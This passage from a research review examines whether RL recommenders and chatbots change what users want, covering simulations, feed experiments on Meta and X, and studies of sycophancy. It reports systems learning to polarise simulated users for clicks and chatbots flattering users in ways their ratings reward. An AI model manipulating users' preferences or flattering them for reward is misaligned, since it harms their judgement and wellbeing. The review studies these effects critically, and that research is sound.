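Many recommenders predict how likely a user is to click each item and show the items with the highest predictions. According to *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way to convert such systems to RL, this brings short-term gains but can make a feed repetitive and narrow because it ignores whether people stay longer or come back. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* that a product change can look beneficial in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet produce less total value than the old version because users have left.

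To improve retention, a platform has to reward each recommendation for what the user does later, and RL is designed for delayed rewards. In late 2024, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tested an RL system on a fifth of its users. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). The paper describes even a 0.02 per cent gain in retention as highly significant at that scale.

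Pinterest has also trained its recommender for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates the result using metrics such as successful sessions, total time spent and the numbers of daily, weekly and monthly users. These all measure activity, so they cannot show whether the system also changed people's tastes.

Experimenting on live users is risky, so some developers train their recommenders on simulated ones. The simulator in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) is a learned model that uses a user's history. When the researchers altered a history, the predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. They consider the model a useful stand-in for the reward, but not a perfect predictor of human behaviour. However, if past recommendations affect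 simulated users' later interests, a policy trained on those users can learn to exploit that effect, whether or not real users react the same way.

### Why some preferences are easier to serve

Suppose a platform has thousands of videos about football and a dozen about lace-making. A lace-maker will soon run out of things to watch. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues give this kind of imbalance as one reason why some preferences lead to more engagement than others. Another is that strong preferences lead to more engagement than mild ones. They represent a user's preferences and an item's attributes as lists of numbers, u and x, and take engagement to be

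u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

If a user's interest in football is 0.2, a video about nothing but football brings a reward of 0.2, which rises to 0.9 if the interest grows to 0.9. The reward also depends on how predictable the user is, because a user who chooses almost at random will often pass over the item that would have brought the highest reward.

Choosing better items cannot raise engagement beyond what the user's present preferences allow, but changing the preferences can.

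### When tampering is learnable and when it is exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They define tampering as *learnable* if the recommender can change a user's hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so. It is *exploited* if, in at least one situation, the trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Tampering can be learnable without being exploited. A direct test for exploitation would need a second training run on users who cannot be influenced, which is possible only in simulation.

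Their own simulation has five users, defined by how likely each is to click on an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

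In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of these users, picked at random. Its input doesn't include the user's identity, only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarising effect into their simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe this as a greatly simplified version of a finding by Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

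The recommender learned by Q-learning, using a table instead of a neural network. Tabular Q-learning provably converges on the policy with the highest expected reward, whereas a deep network might have settled on a good policy that happened to be safe, even if a manipulative one would have earned more reward.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles and used the clicks to infer the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often. The pattern was reversed for right-wing users, and the same three phases appeared with users who were not part of the training.

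The centrist was the exception, as the recommender simply showed this user what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the recommender had learned whom it could influence, but the result also follows from their rule, under which no article changes a centrist. A real centrist might drift towards one side, and the simulation cannot show how an RL system would respond.

### How much depends on the built-in effect

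Whether polarising users increases clicks depends on how strongly they react. Suppose the recommender has already identified its user as the strong left-wing one, and each right-wing article multiplies the probability of a left-wing click by exactly 1.1. Showing 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18, because the right-wing articles raise the probability of a left-wing click from 0.4 to the maximum. But if the factor is 1.02, even one right-wing article lowers the total. The simulation therefore shows that Q-learning can find and use such an effect when it is large enough, but not whether the effect is that large in real users.

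Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple alternative policy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. It earned similar rewards with much less manipulation, so they find it worrying that repeated training runs kept ending in the polarising strategy. The simple policy is not entirely harmless, though, since its random phase also includes some polarising articles.

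Researchers can use the same kind of simulation to study deliberate influence. In his thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs, including one reward for polarising users and one for depolarising them. He warns about future uses but does not claim that anyone does this now or that current systems could.

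### Forecasting shifts before deployment

Kasirzadeh and Evans specified by hand how their simulated users would react. Carroll and colleagues wanted to learn users' reactions from records that platforms already keep, so that a designer could forecast how a new recommender would change users before releasing it.

Such records show the lists each user saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from this history. A fixed formula, the choice model, uses the estimate to predict what the user will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it choose a list, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. The old recommender may already have changed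 existing users' preferences, so another network estimates each user's original preferences from their later choices.

A forecast still leaves the designer to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good and bad changes. They choose some paths that preferences might take and that they are willing to trust, call these "safe shifts", and flag a recommender if it takes users far from them. The distance is

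D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summed over all steps t.

Here xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ is the preferences the user has developed under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences the user would have on the safe path. An item that scores 0.9 under uₜ but 0.2 under uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ adds 0.7 to the distance.

They use two safe paths. One keeps the user's initial preferences throughout, which they call very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is natural preference evolution, which is ideally how preferences would develop if the user could see all available content and had full control over the change. No such user exists, so they approximate this evolution with a recommender that picks items at random.

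The same quantities can serve as a penalty in training. Instead of engagement alone, the recommender maximises

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁·xₜ·u₀ + ν₂·xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ,

where u₀ is the user's initial preferences, uₜʳⁿᵈ is what the preferences would have become under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each term. The recommender does best by showing items that the present user, the original user and the naturally changed user would all enjoy. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

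### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table gives total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each row shows the same choices scored against three sets of preferences. The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned network.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
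|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the RL recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one region of preference space. Their new choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. The myopic recommender, which had a short horizon, pushed users in the same direction but less strongly. With the penalty, the RL recommender kept users much closer to both safe paths.

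Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent that Carroll and colleagues call slight. Companies that value a 0.02 per cent gain in retention would be unlikely to accept a loss near that size. The penalised recommender also has the highest total across the three columns. It was trained to maximise that total, so the result shows that training worked but isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

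On a real platform, designers would have to rely on the learned network. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training inside the network's simulation and tested the results on the true simulated users. The penalised recommender again had a far higher total across the three scores than the unpenalised one (15.52 against 3.36). The network's estimates of how much harm a recommender did were less reliable. For the unpenalised RL system in the table, it estimated a score of 1.28 under initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. A designer using these estimates would still have ranked the two RL systems correctly but would have underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised one.

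### What Carroll and colleagues had to assume

The simulated users follow a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, the users tend to choose preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that Carroll and colleagues do not discuss whether this theory is relevant to people using recommenders.

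Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable in two regions of the preference space, which gave the recommender an incentive to steer them there. They acknowledge that they designed the set-up so that RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. The set-up was also small. Users started from similar preferences, histories were ten steps long, and the recommender chose from only six kinds of list.

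With the learned network, designers don't need to know how preferences change, but they still need a model of how preferences lead to choices. Otherwise, a change in clicks could mean that a user's tastes have changed or that the user now chooses differently. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model, its estimates were still nearly as good as those of a method given the users' true dynamics. They also found that wrong choice models predicted choices less well, which could help designers find better ones. Real users' preferences may depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect from the feed, so learning their dynamics might take far more data.

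### Preferences that follow the feed

Other researchers have studied simpler models, in which they can work out mathematically where users and recommender end up. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Preferences p and items q are arrows of length 1, and a user's affinity for an item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After seeing the item, the user's preferences become

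p + η·(p·q)·q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how strongly the user reacts.

If the recommender repeatedly shows one mildly liked item, the user comes to love it. With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.2, the affinity is 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. A recommender therefore needs very little information about its users to get high ratings. Once it finds an item a user slightly likes and keeps showing it, its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. In this model, high ratings are no evidence that a platform has learned what people wanted before they joined. If the platform has fewer items than users, people with different tastes converge on the same items, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

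Their model also casts doubt on the strategy found by Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender. If two items are exact opposites, the formula moves the user equally far whichever one appears, because disliking one has the same effect as liking the other. A recommender could therefore polarise left-wing users and collect clicks by showing them left-wing articles, so it would have no reason to spend a quarter of the episode showing them articles they dislike. That phase of the strategy depends on the rule that only opposing content polarises.

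Dean and Morgenstern then look for recommendations that leave preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to a user's tastes fails, because the user drifts towards that item. Choosing at random among several well-placed items can work. If a listener's tastes lie midway between folk and jazz, a balanced mix pulls them equally in both directions. The guarantee that preferences will stay put requires a suitable range of items and users who become less sensitive to recommendations over time. The method also requires knowledge of the original preferences, and each recommendation made to measure them may change them.

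The items and their probabilities have to be chosen for each user. A feed that picks at random from everything can itself shift preferences, which makes it a problematic way to represent natural evolution, as Carroll and colleagues do. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues, who assumed the same kind of reaction and modelled everyone as seeing the same randomly chosen content. In the long run, the population almost surely split into two opposed camps. If real people react like this, a penalty for departing from the effects of a random feed could discourage a recommender from preventing polarisation.

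### The same recommender with different users

Curmei and colleagues compare three ways people might react to recommendations, each based on a known psychological effect. They simulate a greedy recommender, which always shows the item with the highest predicted rating.

| Psychological effect | How preferences change | Result with a greedy recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Towards whatever the user sees, liked or not | Preferences converge on one item |
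| Operant conditioning | Towards items that are better than expected, and away from items that are worse | Interest grows, collapses into boredom and starts again |
| Hedonic adaptation | Back to a fixed baseline | Preferences return to the baseline whatever the system shows |

Whether a greedy recommender shifts preferences permanently, temporarily or not at all depends on which effect dominates. If mere exposure does, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would make them like such articles more, and the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would backfire. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their models to data from a real platform. They consider it implausible that repeated recommendations make a user's interest grow without limit, as an earlier model predicts.

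*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a system that estimates users' preferences while those preferences move towards its recommendations. In this setting, algorithms that mostly repeat what has worked so far can polarise users more than ones that keep trying other items.

A recommender can show people a variety of items and still change their preferences. A standard rule called softmax picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings. For users with fixed preferences, it gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. Curmei and colleagues changed the rule so that it shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just been moving. With users who respond to mere exposure, this keeps preferences moving in a circle. The modified rule beat ordinary softmax on both engagement and variety by steering what users liked,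 so a platform that checked only those two measures would have preferred it.

### When the system makes the content

Image and text generators can create new items instead of choosing from a catalogue. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly generates candidates, which users choose between, and is retrained by developers on the ones users prefer. After each round, users' preferences move a little towards the average of what the retrained model produces. When users choose from many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by an exponential function of its reward, as the ideal solution for RLHF does.

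If developers train only on users' picks, an output that both the model and users favor strongly enough at the start eventually displaces all others. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. If developers mix in enough outside data, such as real photographs, the model and its users reach a single stable outcome regardless of where they started.

One experiment used an image generator trained on ten classes of picture and simulated users who at first cared only about aeroplanes. Within 20 rounds, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the images to more than 95 per cent. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cats became the dominant class instead. When real images made up 90 per cent of each round's training data, all ten classes stayed close to equally common, whether users first preferred aeroplanes or cats.

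The experiment was run well outside the conditions that the theory covers. With the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the proof of a single outcome applies only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, whereas the stable runs used 10 per cent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are worst-case. The experiment also provides little evidence about how far a generator can change its users' preferences. These moved by only 1 per cent of the remaining distance in each round, so after 20 rounds more than 80 per cent of the weight was still on the original preferences. Varying this rate did not change the lock-in, which came mainly from the generator adapting to users who already wanted aeroplanes.

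## How much do AI systems change what real people want?

Researchers decide how simulated users react to what they see, but they have to measure how real users react. Several teams have changed people's social media feeds, or given them chatbots that behave in different ways, and then surveyed them. They found mostly small effects and sometimes none, and few of the surveys asked what people wanted rather than what they did, believed or felt.

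### Four kinds of change

Suppose a news feed shows Tom more crime stories for two months. He may click on more of them (a change in behaviour), come to think that crime is rising (a belief), feel colder towards the mayor (an attitude), or want the city to put policing ahead of schools (a preference). Any of these can change without the others. For example, Tom may click more only because the feed now offers him more crime stories. If he no longer wants policing put first after seeing the official crime figures, the underlying change was in his belief about crime.

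Surveys can measure beliefs and attitudes fairly directly, but preferences are harder to isolate. Among the experiments on feeds, a question asking people to rank policy issues comes closest to measuring preferences.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta replaced consenting users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Users did spend substantially less time on the platforms, according to the science news site Scimex.

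*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a second experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers compared a control group with a group that saw less content from sources sharing their politics from 24 September to 23 December, and found no effect on polarization. They surveyed participants after the election, while the feeds were still altered, so the null result cannot be due to an effect wearing off before the survey.

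A third experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group within a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that clicks and reactions also fell, but polarisation and individual political attitudes did not change. Participants did, however, know less about the news. The experiment therefore found two of the four kinds of change, in behaviour and in belief.

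Together these results are good evidence that altering one feature of a feed for three months does little to change adults' political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about what ranked feeds had done before the autumn of 2020, because the participants had already been using those feeds.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

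| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

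Switching the algorithm on shifted people's opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, as measured by an index of all the questions on these topics. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the other party's supporters (affective polarisation).

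Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. Some participants began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

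This may be one reason why the Meta experiments found nothing. It is also a problem for the Dynamic Reward MDP, which uses inaction as its baseline for influence. Turning off a feed's algorithm today does not turn users into the people they would have been without it, because the accounts they follow and their opinions may already reflect years of ranking. Carroll and colleagues' Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops acting on him, but the users in this experiment who left the algorithmic feed did not change back over seven weeks.

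The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. They had chosen to avoid the default, and on average they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The results held after the sample was reweighted to remove such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The effects also appear to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. A platform whose algorithm favoured different content might have a different effect, or none.

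### Hostile posts and engagement

Reordering people's social media feeds for a week can be enough to change how they feel about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered participants' X feeds before they appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

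In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, the last seven with altered feeds for those in the treatment groups. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer at the end than their control group, and those who saw 23 per cent more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues note that American partisans took about three years to cool towards each other by a similar amount. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts while people were scrolling, but the difference had gone by the final survey. The researchers did not measure warmth again after that, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

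A learner rewarded for engagement could come to promote hostile posts if seeing them makes people use the platform more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarised users because polarised users clicked more often. On X, people shown extra hostile posts had higher like rates (5.46 against 4.48 per cent) and reshare rates (1.07 against 0.52 per cent), but neither difference was statistically significant. Time on the site and the number of visits did not change significantly either. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

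These figures don't support the idea that polarising people makes them use a site more, but they cannot rule it out. Kuaishou values gains in retention so small that detecting them takes millions of users. A recommender trained on a whole platform could learn from differences too small to detect among 1,256 people. A week may also be too short for changed feelings to affect how much someone uses the site.

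### Four weeks with a chatbot

The longest randomised trial of chatbot use among these studies is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

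The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Dependence is the closest of these to a preference, since it concerns how much someone wants the system itself. It started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers took that first measurement after a week of use, so it includes any dependence that had already formed.

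With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Dependence was an estimated 0.07 lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the expressive one. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. The advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users, and long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

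Holding time constant makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked to it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. When the analysis adjusts for something the treatment changed, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat engagement as a measure of dependence, because people talked longest with the expressive voice but it did not make them more dependent at a given level of use.

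People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much extra time to spend with it, and a bad month might have led someone to use it more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

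### Advice that takes the user's side

A single conversation can change how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than human advisers. They also sided with the user in 51 per cent of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

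Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants in the third discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

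| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

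The first row reports a belief and the second an intention. Some evidence suggests that the intention would have carried over into behaviour. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent of the letters that people wrote to the other party apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. A friendlier tone did not change the effect on either outcome. Labelling the adviser as an AI made people trust it less and rate it lower, but the reply influenced them just as much.

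People probably wanted to apologise less because they thought they had less to apologise for. If so, this is closer to feedback manipulation than to a preference shift, since a person who later saw the dispute clearly would want to make amends. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, much as the meal assistant left out the salt and calorie figures.

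The size of the effect depends on an unusual comparison between two chatbots with opposite instructions. According to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No participant talked to a chatbot that weighed both sides, so part of the gap could come from the harsh chatbot making people doubt themselves, and not only from the approving one making them surer. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The approving chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. The researchers surveyed participants straight after the conversation and did not check whether they felt the same a week later.

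### Do people reward the advice that harms their judgement?

In these experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also trusted those replies more and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, such ratings would give agreement a higher average reward on these prompts, so training on the ratings could be expected to make a model agree more. Participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often, and users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to rate it lower.

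The comparison was with an openly disapproving chatbot, so people may have preferred approval to being told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. They might have rated a tactful, balanced answer as highly as the flattering one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker signal in datasets of ordinary preferences. One reason is that raters rarely face such a stark choice. The preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable in about 40 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 70 per cent in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement also depended on the stakes of the user's claim. Between low and high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's real users, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the paid workers of HH-RLHF. The two groups saw different prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive. It should still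 concern a company that trains on its users' votes, because the Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement most when a wrong answer could do the most damage.

Some users notice flattery and resent it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. People described testing the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas, asking a rival model the same question, or posing as someone else to see whether the praise continued. One user complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything and fed their health anxiety by supplying illness statistics without question. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation and valued it.

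Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 1.4 per cent of the discussion concerned addiction. They counted keywords in posts found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the figure is not an estimate of how common dependence is among users generally. Their material suggests that users who need a chatbot's praise, or don't notice that it is empty, will reward it and so teach the chatbot to flatter. Users who recognise the praise as empty may punish it. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to distinguish two similar groups.

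### Influence is not yet evidence of an incentive

To show that a learner changes people because doing so brings reward, researchers need evidence of three things: the system's output changes people, the changed people produce more reward than they otherwise would have, and training strengthened the behaviour because of that extra reward. The experiments on feeds and chatbots mostly test the first.

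Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' opinions to the right. The change in opinion may have been a side effect rather than a way of keeping people scrolling. The feed favoured posts that already had many likes, and those posts may have been both more entertaining and more conservative. In that case, the algorithm would have earned just as much engagement from users whose politics didn't change. The study compared two feeds and did not test different ways of training one.

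The sycophancy experiments have the same limitation. People rated the approving reply highly as soon as they had read it, probably because approval is pleasant. The results don't show that becoming surer of themselves made people rate more generously. A chatbot could learn to flatter from such ratings even if flattery didn't affect people's judgement, so the damage to their judgement would be a side effect of seeking high ratings.

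Researchers who vary how a system is trained tend not to measure whether people's preferences change. Han and colleagues varied the weight given to users' heart reactions in training Meta's chatbot, but did not examine whether anyone's beliefs or wants had changed. Wen and colleagues tested people, but only on their mistakes in judging a model's outputs. None of these experiments tests whether RL trained a system to change real people's preferences because the change raised its reward.

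### An experiment that could tell

Such a test would have to vary how much reward a learner gains by changing people and keep everything else the same. A music service could run it on tastes that few people would mind having changed. It could recruit volunteers for four weeks at a time and let RL recommenders choose between folk and jazz, with total listening time as the reward. For the first two weeks, both catalogues would be equally good. For the last two, half of the recommenders would have plenty of good folk and very little jazz, and the other half would have the reverse. Each recommender would train on many groups of volunteers in turn.

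If influencing listeners' tastes increases total listening time, the recommenders whose catalogues will later contain folk should learn to push folk in the first two weeks, even on listeners who would enjoy jazz more at that point, and the others should learn to push jazz. They would lose some listening time early on, but their listeners' tastes would then match the later catalogue.

The early push toward folk might only serve to reveal which listeners like it. To rule out that explanation, the service could give every recommender accurate questionnaire results on each listener's tastes at the halfway point. It would also need a control condition in which listeners move to a different recommender after two weeks, so that the first one can't receive later reward from the tastes it has shaped. If the push appears only where recommenders keep their listeners, training produced it because changing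 those listeners' tastes brought reward.

The researchers could not tell from listening records alone whether the listeners' preferences had changed, because people play what a service offers. They would need to test tastes outside the service before the trial, at the end and some months later, for instance by letting people choose freely from a balanced library. They would also need a group of similar people who did not use the recommender, to estimate how tastes change without it.

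A positive result for music would show that deep RL can learn to change what real people want, but the result might not extend to political opinions or emotional dependence, where people may be harder to change or the reward for changing them may be smaller. Testing those cases directly would mean letting a system practise on people until it learned how to change them. Williams and colleagues thought such an experiment ethically doubtful for that reason, so they used simulated users.

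The usual protections for participants are poorly suited to this kind of study. Cheng and colleagues knew what each chatbot would say, so they could choose mild conflicts and tell participants afterwards that the chatbot's judgement had been assigned. When a system is still learning, researchers cannot describe the risk in advance, because they are trying to find out what it will learn to do to people. Warning participants that the system may learn to change what they want could also alter how they respond. Explaining the study afterwards might not undo the effect either, since users of X kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

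Limited access is another obstacle for outside researchers. They can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but only the company that trains the ranking system can change what it is rewarded for. Companies already retrain these systems on live users and compare the versions by engagement. They could also survey the users in these trials about what they want, without exposing anyone to a new system, but a company that found an effect could choose not to publish it.

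## Which of a person's changing preferences should the learner serve?

Even a company that could measure exactly how its system changes people would have to decide which of their preferences the system should serve. Suppose Alice, worried about her health, tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Carroll and colleagues use a case like this to show that the assistant cannot respect both Alice's original preference and her present one. The choice is even harder if the assistant caused her to change her mind.

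### When no policy suits every version of a person

In a Dynamic Reward MDP, each cognitive state θ has its own scores for everything the system might do. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total score when θ's scores are used at every step, even steps where the person is in another state. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can use it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

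A state is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of bringing the person into it. Ambiguity therefore depends partly on the system, because a more persuasive system can bring the same person into more states with different preferences.

The best policy for Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, depends on which of his preferences the learner serves. The natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, so the best policy for him is never to show the content. The influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100, so the best policy for him is always to show it. If the two Bobs differed only in how much they enjoyed everything, the same policy would be best for both, and the situation would be unambiguous.

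### Why a fuller model does not settle the question

Even when an ordinary MDP includes Bob's state of mind, its designers must still decide whose scores count. The reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) must assign a single number to the step at which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. He is natural before the step (θ) and influenced after it (θ′), so the number could be natural Bob's −100 or influenced Bob's 100. Designers could also use the opinion of a version of Bob who is not present at that step. For example, a person's objections to being manipulated into happiness may matter most when the manipulation has left them too happy to object.

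Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any rule for combining the scores given by different versions of a person. The designer stores the whole history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward equals the value the rule assigns to that history. A standard learner can therefore optimise any such rule, but the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts.

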